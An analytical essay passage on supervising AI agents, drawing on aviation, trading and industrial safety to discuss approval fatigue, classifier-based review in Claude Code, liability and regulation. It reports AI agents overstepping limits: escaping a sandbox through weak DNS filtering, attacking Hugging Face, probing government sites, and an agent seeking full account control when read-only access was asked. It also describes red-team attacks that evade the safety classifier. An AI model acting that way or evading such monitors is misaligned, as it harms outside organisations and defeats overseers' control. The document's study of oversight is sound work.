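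Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that people keep a skill by following what the automation does, but weaker pilots may simply daydream more. Casner and colleagues also hadn't tested the same pilots earlier or compared them with a group that flew without automation, so the study shows that the skills were poor but only suggests that automation eroded them.

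If the result carries over to agents, only the discouraging half applies, because supervising an agent takes almost no hand-eye skill. The work consists almost entirely of knowing how far a task has got and what should come next, and of doubting plausible readings, which are the things the pilots failed at.

### The fiftieth request

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked by default for the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By the summer of 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched the requests off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

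Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the people who still answered requests approved 97% of them. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they reviewed, because most of the commands were probably safe and a perfect reviewer would also have approved nearly all of them. Much stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

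This is the closest thing we have to a direct measurement of approval fatigue in people who work with agents, and it agrees with what Bainbridge would have predicted. It probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the testers had little to lose when the projects weren't their own, and because Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing the approval requests with something else. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and real users would have to do several times better before anyone could call the approvals a safeguard.

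Claude Code users pushed back more often on larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Some no doubt rejected a plan because it was inconvenient rather than dangerous. Still, the gap suggests that users think more carefully when they are asked to make a few decisions that matter to them instead of many minor ones.

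Supervision also changes as people gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models. New users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users.

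The rise in interruptions seems to be evidence against complacency, because a complacent supervisor should interrupt less over time. Experienced users may have learned when an agent needs watching, and moved by themselves from being in the loop to supervisory control, much as trading firms did. But someone who no longer approves each step can correct the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions would rise even if nobody's judgment had improved. Anthropic also points out that manual approval was the default, so part of the shift away from it may reflect users' preferences. And the data leave out the times that users should have stepped in and didn't, which a test of supervision would have to count.

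### How much is measured, and how much argued

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the longer people supervise agents, the less able they become to do it. It is a position paper, and its evidence on this point is indirect. The studies it cites found, for example, that people rely too much on AI suggestions, and that people who wrote essays with AI showed weaker brain connectivity while they did so. Neither finding shows whether someone who has supervised agents for two years catches fewer of their errors than at the start. A study like that of Casner and colleagues, with programmers in place of pilots, would provide much better evidence.

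The most original part of the paper describes a feedback loop that no autopilot could create. AI companies often train models on users' reactions, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next model then produces more of them, and its mistakes become harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility they have not observed, but it is plausible because they also cite evidence that users prefer and trust models that flatter them. A company could check for the loop by comparing the approvals it trains on with rested experts' verdicts on the same actions.

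*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, reports fieldwork that shows in more detail what supervisors miss. (Passi also co-wrote the position paper, so the two are not independent.) The fieldwork followed scientists in a computational biology laboratory who were testing whether coding agents could do ordinary lab work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's final numbers were within the permitted margin of error, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed, to represent the whole group.

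The lead researcher described another error that would be even harder to see. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. An agent that moves data from one kind to the other can shift every label by one video frame, so that each describes the wrong moment in the fly's movement. The program runs without reporting an error, and the graph still looks right.

These are a few cases from one laboratory, so we can't estimate from them how often such errors occur. They show that a supervisor can look carefully at a correct-looking result and learn nothing about how the agent got it. The scientists caught the one-fly shortcut because they knew the proper method and had time to go back through the records. A person clicking "approve" may not have that knowledge or time.

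### More time, but more to read

A supervisor of agents often has much more time than a pilot. The Air France copilots had less than a minute. Someone who checks an agent's data analysis, draft contract or new code can often take an hour or a week without anything getting worse in the meantime. Bainbridge ended by observing that "humans working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers". The aviation findings about sudden takeover therefore apply only weakly to many agent tasks. They still apply where an agent can delete a database or send a payment before anyone has looked.

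People may not get to use the time, however. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, argues that companies adopt agents to work faster than people can, then expect a person to check the output at the agents' speed. Suppose a task would take someone eight hours, an agent does it in one, and a careful check takes two. An agent that runs without a break then needs two full-time reviewers. A company with only one has to slow the agent down or let half its work through without a careful check.

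Agents can produce a surprising amount of text even for trivial work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US cities, among those where presidents were born, lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Like the operators at Milford Haven during their flood of alarms, a user may have all the necessary information but no practical way of finding it. Friedrichsen describes plans that run to a hundred lines or more, are nearly always correct, and sound completely confident throughout, even when one step near the end is wrong.

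Nobody licenses the people who supervise AI agents, and most users have had no training in supervising them. US pilots may not fly by instruments after six months without practice, a limit that reflects research on how fast such knowledge fades, but no equivalent rule applies to users of agents. Many users do know the work itself because they learned it before agents existed, much as the plant operators Bainbridge described had learned theirs before automation. Today's evidence therefore probably comes from better supervisors than agents will have in twenty years.

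The supervisor of an agent is usually also the person who wants the task done, and so has a reason to approve the agent's work. In US share trading, the market access rule does not let the trader who wants an order to go through control the checks on it. Pilots also want to complete their task, but a pilot who ignores a problem is on board the aircraft, while the harm from an agent's careless email may fall on someone the user never meets.

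Agents also produce text that can persuade a reviewer. A faulty altimeter misled three quarters of Casner's pilots just by showing the wrong number, without having been trained on what pilots find convincing. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was right. Experienced programmers similarly treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do.

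Several of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose come from older industries or resemble practices there. Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the agent's, take breaks, hand over to someone else after a while, and regularly do the work themselves without AI. A company could have someone other than the user approve risky actions. It could also plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, as the research firm did with its dangerous commands.

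Bainbridge advised against something close to that last idea, warning that operators who see a computer fail more often, even when the failures are artificial, will stop trusting it. The objection is weaker for agents, whose users seem to trust them too much already, and a company could tell reviewers straight after each test that the error had been planted. The results would also show managers what share of bad actions their staff stop, which almost none of them now know. Managers could just as easily use that figure to rank employees, a danger that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

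### Handing the check to another AI

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by giving the approvals to an AI. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have by default sent each action to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks it. In one case inside the company, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the classifier blocked Claude's attempt to assign a role with full control of the account.

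The three industries are little help in judging this arrangement, because their many automatic checks make simpler comparisons. A broker's check compares an order with a number, and a plant's shutdown system compares a pressure with a limit. An AI reviewer has to work out what a command would do and whether the user would want it. However, Sellen and Horvitz recall in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* that when autopilots first turned pilots into monitors, some specialists asked whether computers should monitor the pilots instead.

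*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that even a mediocre AI reviewer is worth having. It responds to a study of laboratory safety that concluded AI models were unsafe for such work because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour multiplies failure rates, as plant engineers do for their safeguards. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI independently spots 70%, together they miss only 6%, instead of the 20% the researcher would miss alone. For a tired researcher who spots only half, adding the AI cuts the share missed from 50% to 15%.

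These figures are illustrative rather than experimental. Radpour accepts that the benefit shrinks if the researcher and the AI make the same mistakes, or if the researcher relaxes because the AI is there. With the AI still catching 70%, the researcher would have to go from catching 80% to catching less than a third before the pair missed more than the researcher used to miss alone. But the testers who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands showed that people can drop that far.

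Anthropic ran its classifier on the same 1,053 commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%. It did no worse late in a session than early on. In this test, then, adding an AI reviewer to a tired person greatly increased the number of commands caught. The testers added almost nothing to the classifier's total, since they had refused only six of the 116 commands it missed. Together they caught 89.6%.

If the errors had been independent, the testers would probably have refused about 16 of those 116 commands. Apparently the commands that got past the classifier also tended to look harmless to people. The comparison is rough, especially if many testers saw the same few commands, but it suggests that even a person and a model can miss the same things. Two models probably overlap more, since models often make the same mistakes.

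The experiment could not measure that overlap, because researchers chose the dangerous commands. In real use, the worrying command is one that the agent chose because it misjudged the danger, and a similar model may misjudge it in the same way. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was found in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The lower rate is encouraging, but users chose which kind of session to run, and a model graded the harm, so any harm that models tend to overlook would be missing from both figures.

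An AI reviewer also faces deliberate attempts to evade it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, wrote attacks designed to get past the classifier. The share that succeeded fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic rightly warns that the 7% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may not have looked at the agent's work for hours. The AI handles the easy approvals and leaves the hard ones to the user, as Bainbridge described. But unlike a stalling aircraft, a coding agent can wait while the user reads through what it has done.

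## Do the commercial and legal pressures carry over?

Most safeguards for AI agents take money or time. Careful reviewers have to be paid, and a delay before each email annoys the user. Trading firms, airlines and chemical companies adopted similar safeguards partly because failures hurt them when they went without. AI companies and their customers will probably adopt safeguards too if failures hurt them in the same way.

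### How safety came to pay

When Knight Capital's trading software went wrong in August 2012, other traders saw strange price movements within minutes and soon knew which firm was behind them. Knight had copied new code to seven of its eight servers, and an old function on the eighth kept sending orders. Knight bore nearly all of the loss, more than $460 million. Investors rescued it with $400 million in exchange for most of the company, and it merged with a rival the next year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, so its carelessness cost it far more in trading losses than in regulatory penalties.

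Even in aviation, tracing a failure can take years. A Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991, and US investigators could not find the cause. Another crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994. The investigators did not conclude until 1999 that the second aircraft's rudder had probably moved the opposite way to the pilots' command, and they later blamed the same fault for the first crash. The two crashes killed 157 people, and airlines kept flying 737s throughout.

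The operator also doesn't always bear the loss. The gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people who lived near the plant. Union Carbide, the American majority owner of the plant's operator, settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million. Knight Capital lost about the same amount, before adjusting for inflation, in a 45-minute trading failure that injured no one.

A regulator that can withdraw permission to operate has a stronger threat than a fine. After the second crash of a 737 MAX, in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the type, and US airlines couldn't fly it again for 20 months. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. But the FAA had let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, even though it estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

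An investigation into one company's accident could also cost its rivals money. A month after Air France Flight 447 crashed in June 2009, French investigators published a first report on the faulty speed readings. By the end of August, EASA had ordered every airline that flew the A330 or A340 with the same make of speed sensor to fit at least two from another maker. Publication achieves less without such an order. In 2006 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents but can't make rules, recommended a national standard for combustible dust. The government had not adopted one by February 2008, when sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people.

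### Who would notice, and who would pay?

An agent's failure is easiest to trace when it harms a customer who has kept a record of it. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer that he could apply after his flight for the reduced fare offered to bereaved travellers. The airline refused his claim and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer's main evidence was a screenshot he had kept. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

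Outsiders may not notice when an agent enters their systems. Two of the companies whose systems Claude models entered during security tests noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Even an outsider who notices may not know whom to blame, because an agent's request to a website carries no reliable equivalent of an aircraft's registration number. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that Transluce, a group that evaluates AI, had found that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this detail.

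Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can easily attribute harm, with social media, where they can't. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. The taxi relied on learned systems, so commercial and legal pressures can work on AI when the harm is physical and easy to attribute.

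With social media, the harm is spread over many users and hard to separate from the other influences on their lives. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about how much these services damage teenagers' mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to one young user, but only after a long trial about that user's life.

Agents do some work of each kind:

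| Use of an agent | Who probably bears the harm | How easily someone could trace it | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying bills or buying goods | The user | Easily, from payment records | Transport |
| Changing a company's live software | The company and its customers | Usually, if the logs survive | Transport |
| Screening job applicants | Rejected applicants | Hardly at all, since applicants don't see one another's results | Social media |
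| Advising on health or money | The user, perhaps years later | With difficulty, since the harm has other possible causes | Social media |
| Searching other organisations' websites | The other organisations | Only if they notice and can identify the agent | Neither |

The last row fits neither model because an intrusion can do sudden and obvious damage, like a crash, yet leave nobody obviously responsible.

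Law can move some of the loss back to the companies that sell agents. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect excessively hard to prove, which would help victims who have no access to a model's workings. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A patient harmed because a doctor relied on a faulty summary might have a claim, while an applicant whom an agent wrongly screened out would need some other law.

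### Licences and investigators

The United States does not require a licence to sell a general-purpose AI agent, so regulators have none to revoke. Some of the pressure still comes through licences that customers hold. A broker is responsible for a faulty order whether a person or an agent produced it, and could lose the right to trade. Households and most offices have no such licence, so this pressure does not apply to them.

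California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that might help investigators, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. But the law defines such incidents narrowly, and the state keeps the reports confidential, publishing only an anonymised summary once a year. A rival developer could not learn from such a summary which part of its own system to check, whereas airlines could from the report on Air France 447.

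AI companies have so far published more than these laws require. OpenAI disclosed that the agent which reached an outside chatbot in September had exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Other developers could check their sandboxes for the same gap, much as airlines could check their speed sensors, but nobody ordered the developers to. METR's researchers could examine the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI gave them access, whereas air accident investigators don't need the airline's permission.

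### What buyers forbid

Customers can set their own limits without waiting for a regulator. KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, reported in its September 2026 US survey that 49% of organisations had defined high-risk situations in which they do not allow AI to make decisions autonomously. An earlier KPMG survey, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, found that 43% had a similar restriction on agents.

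This is evidence that buyers see a danger and act on it, though the figure leaves out about half of them. The survey also doesn't establish what each organisation counts as high-risk, or whether software enforces the ban. A ban that exists only in a policy document depends on every employee and agent following it.

Use of agents is growing faster than these restrictions. In the same survey, 62% of organisations were building, testing or deploying agents, up from 53% one quarter earlier, and the share working with several agents together rose from 6% to 25%. The share of leaders who trusted their ability to manage AI risks at scale also rose, from 57% to 73%. This rise came in the same quarter that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can't be explained by a lack of incidents in the news.

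KPMG (2026) found in the previous quarter's survey that 52% of the organisations planned to reduce the risk from agents mainly by having a person validate outputs without overseeing each action. The organisations also disagreed about who should answer for AI decisions: 32% chose the chief executive or executive committee, 34% another named executive, 14% the head of a business unit and 10% a central committee. The market access rule, by contrast, requires a US broker's chief executive to certify its automatic checks personally.

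*While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (Technology Magazine, 2026) reports that nearly half of the business leaders in KPMG's global survey for the second quarter had already scaled back agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. This supports the view that the market disciplines bad products, but here buyers were responding to expense, which they see in every month's bill. They may never notice the harm done by an agent's misleading email.

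### Rules that take years and models that last months

Aviation regulators could spend years on a rule because the aircraft it covered would still be flying when they finished. The DO-178B software guidelines were published in 1992 and used until 2011. Boeing got the 737 MAX approved in 2017 as an amendment to the approval the first 737 had received 50 years earlier. Chemical plants also run for decades, and their owners change them a piece at a time.

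AI companies replace their models within months. Political institutions move much more slowly, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that models had struggled to produce a single coherent line of code four years earlier, and now wrote most of the software at the big AI companies.

The EU's AI Act shows why legal pressures are difficult to carry over to general-purpose agents, because its human-oversight requirement depends on how a system is used. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding the system's limits, disregarding or overriding its output, and stopping it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, but an agent that books holidays would normally fall outside the high-risk category. An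 employer that uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, however, may take on the maker's legal duties.

The EU passed the Act in 2024, and Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, with the technical standards still unfinished, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the article. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Companies will have replaced today's models several times by then.

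A late rule can still be a good one if it doesn't depend on how the model works. Article 14's duty to provide a way of stopping the system will make as much sense in 2027 as it did in 2024, just as a broker's limit on order size applies to whatever software sends the order. Article 14's weakness is that it requires overseers to be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but being able to do so doesn't ensure that they will. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were able to refuse the dangerous commands but approved most of them.

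Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined US legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. That power to block would be closer to a licensing requirement than anything frontier developers have faced.

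The waiting period would do less for the oversight of agents already on sale, because it restricts a developer's use of a model in research and doesn't directly delay the model's release to customers. Sixty days is also a short time to learn from an accident, since US regulators took almost five months to publish their report on the Flash Crash. But it is long enough for a good deal of outside testing, which may be the more realistic aim.

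David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the large companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, and that the plan would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. Aviation partly supports his argument, because certifying an airliner is so expensive that few companies try. Congress could address much of this objection by applying the law only to the most powerful models, as Amodei's title suggests. That would leave out smaller models that anyone can download and modify, which VandeHei and Allen note separately worry safety advocates.

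### When companies stop

OpenAI halted work on its most capable models twice in 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on models it was preparing for release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the largest planned training run also stayed on hold. The company also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing. The model that escaped had not been monitored because the company had underestimated what it could do.

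The second pause followed the escape to an outside chatbot in September and covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the latest models. OpenAI later said it lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Anthropic made similar choices after its own incidents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, Beijing Business Today reported, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen.

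The August pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI's business. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) described investors who were disappointed that quarterly revenue had grown only 18%, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. A company that cared only about the next quarter would have been reluctant to delay its future models then.

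Liu also reported a more cynical view from online commenters, that "paused for safety" might become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a real safety pause from a failed run. The incidents here were real and public, so the cynical view seems unlikely to be the whole story, but it would be harder to dismiss if a pause followed no known incident.

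OpenAI lost less from the pauses than an airline loses from a grounding. ChatGPT and the service that other companies use to build on OpenAI's models kept running in September, so the company lost time on future products but kept its current income. It also decided for itself when to resume, whereas Boeing had to convince regulators before the 737 MAX could fly again.

Companies may find it hard to pause for much longer on their own. In ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, though OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. They signed a voluntary accord at the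 White House later that month. But Trump had already ruled out "putting on brakes", and by early December VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. These companies would have less reason to ask for a law that binds their rivals if caution were already profitable enough.

### Do unreliable agents lose customers?

Narayanan and Kapoor take a hopeful view of these incentives. They expect buyers to reject agents they can't rely on, and point out that the most consequential uses of AI already face strong "speed limits" from regulation and the harm errors cause. Driverless cars took over two decades to develop because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Competition can also reward caution. Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and reports that those companies usually then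 became more interested in those practices. This is his own account and it flatters Anthropic, but it is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce.

On the other reading, buyers reward autonomy now because they see its benefits at once, but not the harms that are rare or fall on other people. A made-up example shows how both readings can be right. Suppose an agent saves a firm $2 on each task, but one task in 10,000 goes wrong, causing $50,000 of damage. The damage averages $5 per task, so the agent does more harm than good. If the firm bears all of the damage, it loses an average of $3 per task and should stop using the agent. If 90% of the damage falls on other people, the firm's share averages 50 cents per task, and it gains an average of $1.50.

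Even a firm that bore all the damage might take years to find out. At 1,000 tasks a year, it would have about a 90% chance of no failures in the first year, and its managers would reasonably conclude that the agent was a bargain. The company that sells the agent is in a much better position to know. If its customers ran a million tasks a day, about 100 would go wrong daily. The company would not see all of these failures, since some would harm strangers with no reason to contact it, and it would have little commercial reason to publish its failure rate unless its rivals' rates were worse.
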